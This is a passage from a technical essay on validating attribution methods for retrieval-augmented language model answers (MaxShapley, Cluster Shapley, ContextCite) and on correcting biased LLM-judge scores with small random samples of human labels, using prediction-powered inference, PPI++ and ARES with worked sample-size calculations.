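The researchers tested it against two references. The more demanding one, which they call FullShapley, reruns the answering model on every possible selection of the sources, which means 64 runs for six sources. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the Shapley values of those scores are the reference. The other reference is a set of relevance labels for 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, on which two annotators reached a consensus.

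On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, MaxShapley's ranking had a Kendall correlation above 0.5 with FullShapley's. The correlation was only moderate on MS MARCO, whose texts were sometimes confusing even for people. MaxShapley's agreement with human relevance labels was high. On MuSiQue, the average overlap between the sources it ranked highest and those people marked was 0.88, whereas random choice would give about 0.24 for a question with two relevant sources out of six. MaxShapley achieved this overlap with 5.4% of FullShapley's computation.

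FullShapley depends on what the model writes from each selection, which MaxShapley does not use, so the two could have disagreed and the test is not simply circular. However, they share several assumptions. In each experiment, the same language model wrote the answers, judged them for FullShapley and scored support for MaxShapley, so any systematic error it makes could affect both methods. Both methods also use the Shapley rule to divide the credit.

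The most important shared assumption is in the judge's instructions, which are to prefer correct answers based on evidence to correct guesses and to give unsupported answers 0. In case 2, a model that receives only passage D and still writes "1931" should therefore get a low score, and A and B would get credit for supporting the answer. FullShapley and relevance labels would then credit A and B in both cases, as MaxShapley does. Comparing MaxShapley with either one can't show that its credits reflect what the model used, though MaxShapley may still be a fair way to pay sources for supporting the answer.

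FullShapley is also an unreliable reference. In one example, the model gave two almost identical answers describing the writer Connie May Fowler as a memoirist. The judge scored one 0.3 and the other 1.0, and repeated both scores in ten runs. The higher-scored answer had the same sources plus an irrelevant one, which would therefore seem to add 0.7 to the value of that selection. The researchers reduced such noise by setting FullShapley's credits below 0.05 to zero, which raised its correlation with MaxShapley by up to 0.113. The correction is sensible, but it also makes FullShapley's credits look more like MaxShapley's, which are already zero for unsupported sources.

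*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* tests a narrower question, which is how closely its faster method, Cluster Shapley, matches exact Shapley values. The method groups similar documents, calculates one Shapley value per group and splits it evenly within the group. The test covers 48 questions about Amazon products, with eight reviews each. Because the test only measures how good the approximation is, Cluster Shapley and the exact calculation deliberately use the same language model's scores of the summaries. Giving every review the same value produced an average error above 150%, and assigning value by similarity to the question produced one above 30%.

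### Telling agreement from circularity

Researchers have to compare a method with the quantity it is meant to estimate, so that kind of agreement is legitimate. The reasoning becomes circular when they use the same result to argue that the quantity was the right one to estimate, or that the method is more faithful than one with a different aim. Cluster Shapley's small errors are a reason to trust its calculations, but they aren't evidence that the judge's scores reflect what influenced the summary.

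A useful question is whether the method could have failed the test if it had worked exactly as intended.

| Method | Test | Could the exact method do badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Top-1 drop | No, it has the largest possible drop by definition |
| Cluster Shapley | Exact Shapley values of the same judge's scores | No, only the shortcut can cause errors |
| ContextCite | LDS on new random removals | Yes, if the effects of sources don't add up |
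| MaxShapley | FullShapley | Yes, if support doesn't predict the quality of new answers |

ContextCite's high LDS is informative even though the test suits the method, because it shows that a simple sum predicts how the model reacts to new deletions. It doesn't establish that deletions are the right way to define use.

Several cross-checks can separate the two kinds of agreement. One is to build explanations with several measures and grade them with several, leaving out the cases where the same measure does both. Monteiro Paes and colleagues produced a grid that allows this, with six measures used to build explanations and three of those six also used to grade them. With language-model judges, one model can build the attributions and an unrelated one can grade them. Ideally, people would also check a sample, since two models can be lenient in the same way.

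A stronger check is to test an explanation built from deletions on another kind of change, such as changing 1931 to 1941 in A and B or planting an instruction. Both provide evidence about what caused the answer without relying on deletions.

A method that never consults the answering model, such as answer-to-passage matching, is also worth including in every comparison. Answer-to-passage matching gets full marks on relevance labels in both footbridge cases, and the entailment model in the MIRAGE experiments did about as well as a method that reads the answering model's internals. When such a method finishes near the top, the text alone is enough to do well on the test, so a high score can't be evidence of what the answering model used.

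## Correcting judge scores with a smaller set of human labels

When researchers compare two explanation methods with an LLM judge, the gap between the two scores usually matters more than the scores themselves. A lenient judge can still get the gap right if it is equally lenient with both methods. Researchers can check this with a few hundred human labels and, if the judge is more lenient with one method, use those labels to correct the scores.

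### When the judge's errors cancel

Write $H_X$ for the average score that people would give method X's explanations, $J_X$ for the judge's average, and $b_X$ for the judge's bias. Then

$$J_X = H_X + b_X, \qquad J_Y = H_Y + b_Y,$$

$$J_X - J_Y = (H_X - H_Y) + (b_X - b_Y).$$

If the two biases are equal, the last bracket is zero and the judge's gap equals the human gap. In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a judge's general leniency cancels in this way, but the extra score it gives its own outputs cancels only if it generated both sets.

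A judge can have the same error rates on two methods and still bias their scores by different amounts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good citations and 30% of bad ones, whichever method produced them. A method with 80% good citations then scores 0.78, and one with 70% scores 0.72. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. When the error rates are equal across methods, the gap in judge scores is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.6.

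*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can largely cancel out in a comparison of two models or reverse their ranking. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers, without seeing which option each model finally chose. On law questions, it overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so its estimated gap between them (0.025) was close to the true gap (0.026). On biology questions, it underrated Gemma (0.699 instead of 0.766) and overrated Qwen (0.826 instead of 0.718), which put Qwen ahead by 0.127 when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.048.

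The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since the judge graded the reasoning and the answer key covers only the final choice. A model can choose the right option through bad reasoning.

### Prediction-powered inference

The remedy is to have people label a small random sample of the items that the judge scored, and to add the average difference to the judge's overall average:

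$$\hat H_X = J_X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i).$$

Here $J_X$ is the judge's average over all $N$ items, and $h_i$ and $j_i$ are the human and judge scores of the $i$-th labelled item. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the approach its name and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a simple average it is an old tool of survey statisticians, who call it the difference estimator. Its standard error is

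$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{h-j}^2}{n} + \frac{s_j^2}{N}},$$

where $s_{h-j}$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $s_j$ that of the judge's scores. The second term is small when $N$ is large.

The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is. A bad judge produces differences that vary a lot, which widens the margin of error, but it doesn't push the estimate in either direction. The labelled items, on the other hand, have to be a random sample of the items that the score is about. Labels from an earlier model's answers or from the shortest answers won't do, and neither will labels for disputed cases only, like those that the TREC researchers had re-judged. (If some items had a higher chance of selection than others, and the researcher knows those chances, weighting can repair this.)

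The judge must also be independent of the labelled items. If someone adjusts its prompt until it agrees with those labels, it will look more accurate on them than on the other items, and the correction will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a variant for cases where the same labels must both train the judge and correct its scores.

### An example where the order reverses

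Suppose a judge scores the explanations of methods X and Y on a large set of questions, and people label a random 100 explanations from each method.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on the large set | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Human minus judge on 100 labelled items | −0.09 | 0 |
| Corrected score | 0.71 | 0.76 |

X led by 0.04 before the correction, and Y leads by 0.05 after it. But the correction is itself an estimate from 100 items. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, each correction has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{100} = 0.04$. With independent samples, the standard error of the corrected gap is

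$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.04^2} \approx 0.057.$$

This leaves out the sampling error in the judge's averages on the large set. The 95% interval for Y's lead runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, so it is still unclear which method is better. The labels do show that the judge's original ranking was not reliable enough to report.

To bring the standard error down to 0.02, the researcher needs $2 \times 0.4^2 / 0.02^2 = 800$ labels per method. Even that leaves a fair chance of missing a real gap of 0.05. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for planning such a study, which in this case becomes

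$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.4^2 + 0.4^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

labels per method. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The example also shows why the sample must be random. Suppose the human score minus the judge score for X averages −0.02 on short answers and −0.16 on long ones, and half of the answers are short. If annotators label only the short answers because they are quicker to read, X's corrected score is 0.78 and X still appears to win. Labeling more short answers would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

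### How much the judge saves

Eight hundred labels per method is a lot for a technique intended to save labels. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 970 labels per method, so the judge saves less than a fifth of the work. If all the scores are yes or no, a standard deviation of 0.4 means the judge and the annotators disagree on about one item in six.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

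$$\hat H_X = \lambda J_X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - \lambda j_i).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original formula, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the average of the human labels. The method uses the weight that gives the smallest variance. In the example, the best weights are about 0.64 for X and 0.56 for Y, and the number of labels required per method falls from 800 to about 660.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a somewhat larger saving in human labels on product search, where the score was the share of relevant products among the top four results. With 30 labelled searches, adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. Reaching that error with human labels alone would have required about 48 labelled searches. Judging 3,000 further searches helped almost as much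 as judging 60,000, so beyond about a hundred judged items per label, precision is limited mainly by the number of human labels.

Divekar also used 100 labels to rank three versions of a working search system, and a test on real customers confirmed the ranking. The judge's scores alone could not distinguish the versions. The judge may have accepted many irrelevant products, which would both raise the scores and shrink the gaps between them. This seems likelier than Divekar's explanation that an upward bias inflated all three scores similarly, because by the algebra above an equal bias would have left the gaps intact.

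### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, brought this correction to RAG evaluation. ARES first has a language model write questions and answers from the documents, including deliberately wrong ones. It then trains three small judges on them, one each for the relevance of the passage, the relevance of the answer, and what the paper calls answer faithfulness, meaning support. The judges score each RAG system's output, and a set of human labels corrects the averages. (The same labels also decide when to stop training the judges, which slightly compromises their independence.)

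For the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems by mixing right and wrong examples, with true success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. When ARES ranked the systems by passage relevance on Natural Questions, Kendall's tau between its ranking and the true order was 0.44 with 25 to 100 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400. The researchers recommend using at least about 150 labels.

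That number shouldn't be applied to comparisons of explanation methods. The mock systems differed in how many wrong examples they contained but not in what kind, so the judge's error rates should have been about the same for all of them. When error rates are the same, a biased judge still ranks the systems correctly. ARES also uses one labelled set for all systems, which is why it needs 78% fewer labels than labelling 150 outputs from each. But a correction from one shared set adds the same amount to every score, so in the example it would lower X and Y equally and leave X in front.

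Fiedler's biology questions show that sharing can even do harm. Fiedler first used another kind of correction, which estimates how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers and works back to the true share of right ones. With error rates from Qwen's answers applied to both models, the gap went from −0.127 to −0.330, further from the true 0.048. With labels for both models and the weighted formula from *PPI++*, it came out at about 0.14. That is the right sign but too large, and most of the intervals excluded the true value. A poor judge shouldn't bias this estimate, so the labelled questions may have been unrepresentative by chance. (Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two kinds of correction and work out when the prediction-powered kind is more precise.)

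ARES estimated support on real data, using answers that people had labelled for an earlier benchmark. For dialogues about Wikipedia topics, it put the share of supported answers at 0.478, when the true share was 0.458, even though the judge was right only 62.5% of the time. An estimate from 200 human labels alone would have a standard error of about 0.035. With such a judge, the plain correction would raise this to about 0.043, unless nearly all of the judge's errors went in the same direction. The estimate was therefore probably close because of the human labels, and the judge may have made it slightly worse.

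### Labelling the same questions for both methods

The 800 labels per method assume that X and Y have separate random samples. It is usually better to draw one sample of questions and label both methods' explanations for each. The quantity to average is then the difference between the two corrections on the same question, and its variance is

$$s_X^2 + s_Y^2 - 2\rho\, s_X s_Y,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's errors on X and on Y. With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error from 100 questions falls from 0.057 to 0.04, and 400 questions are enough for 0.02. That makes 800 labels in total instead of 1,600.

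Miller recommends pairing when comparing language models because the same questions are hard for most models. (Miller gives the reduction in variance as a third when the correlation is 0.5 and the variances are equal, but the formula gives a half.) Here the relevant correlation is between the judge's errors on the methods being compared, and it could be weaker. It should be positive if the judge tends to make errors on the same passages regardless of which method identifies them.

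Pairing also means that, when comparing explanations, only the questions where the methods disagree need labels. If X and Y both name passages A and B for the footbridge question, any consistent annotator or judge will give them the same score, so the difference is zero. If the methods disagree on 40% of questions, the researcher can label a random sample of those and multiply the average difference by 0.4 to estimate the average difference across all questions.

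### Counting questions, not labels

The formulas so far treat every labelled item as independent. But one answer can contain several cited sentences, and a judge that misunderstands the question may misjudge all of them. If 100 labels come from 25 questions with four citations each, and the errors within a question are all alike, there are only 25 independent observations and the standard error of each correction is 0.08 instead of 0.04. In Miller's data, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test whose 9,622 questions came from 588 passages.

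The bootstrap handles this without a special formula. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeping both methods' explanations and all their labels with each question, and recalculates the corrected gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The labelled and unlabelled questions must be drawn separately, as in Fiedler's study. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

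### High correlations and close methods

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it ranks many systems much as people do, as in the TREC study. That agreement is weak evidence that the judge can correctly order two methods with similar scores. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so a judge that reverses only the best two still has a Kendall's tau of 0.96 with the human ranking.

Including weak systems inflates the correlation further. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 retrieval systems in which tau between machine and human labels was 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau was 0.84, so the two kinds of label disagreed on the order of about 8% of the remaining pairs of systems. One system scored 0.81 with the machine labels and 0.63 with the human ones.

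Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, examined how well ROUGE ranks pairs of summarization systems with similar scores. ROUGE is an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. When two systems were less than half a ROUGE point apart, the ROUGE ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. Half a point was also the average improvement that new papers reported.

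Significance tests on the judge's scores alone don't correct the judge's bias, because a larger judged set reduces only the sampling error. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that machine labels showed nearly all the significant differences that human labels did, but also many that human labels didn't. With equal numbers of both kinds of label, there were fewer of these false positives, but still a worrying number.

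Brabant suggests computing the correlation across systems for each question and then averaging, which at least removes the effect of question difficulty. For choosing between two particular methods, though, human labels on those two are more useful than a correlation across forty others.

### What the labels stand for

The correction moves the judge's score towards the standard that the annotators applied, including their habits of stopping early or relying on what they already know. If they labelled support, the corrected score is a better estimate of support, but it still doesn't measure faithfulness. In case 2 of the footbridge example, an annotator and a judge will both accept a citation of passage A, so the difference between their scores is zero and the corrected score stays at 1, whether or not the model used A.

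The same formula works with any reference, so a researcher could replace the human label with the result of a removal test. The test might score an explanation 1 if deleting the passages it names cuts the answer's probability by at least half, and 0 otherwise. That takes two passes through the model per explanation, or 1,600 for 800 explanations, which is far less work than 800 human labels. If the model returns only text, the researcher could estimate the probabilities by sampling five answers to each of the two prompts, which would take 8,000 generations.

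However, the removal test takes only two passes per explanation, so it would be simpler to run it on every explanation and drop the judge. The correction makes sense only for a reference that needs more computation, such as exact Shapley values. With ten passages per question, these take 1,024 passes per answer, or about 820,000 for 800 questions.

Even then, the judge has to predict the reference reasonably well, and a judge given only the text may not. Suppose every explanation names A and B, but half of the questions are like case 1, where the model needs the passages, and half are like case 2, where it doesn't. The judge gives every explanation a score of 1, while the removal test gives 1 in case 1 and 0 in case 2. The average correction is therefore −0.5, and the corrected score is 0.5. This is correct by the removal standard, but the removal results alone would have given the same estimate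 with the same margin of error.

The correction would also carry over in full any errors in the removal tests, such as giving no credit to a passage that has a duplicate or that the model read but didn't need. Changing 1931 to 1941 in both passages would be a better reference for case 2, but someone would have to write a consistent false version of the evidence for every question in the sample.
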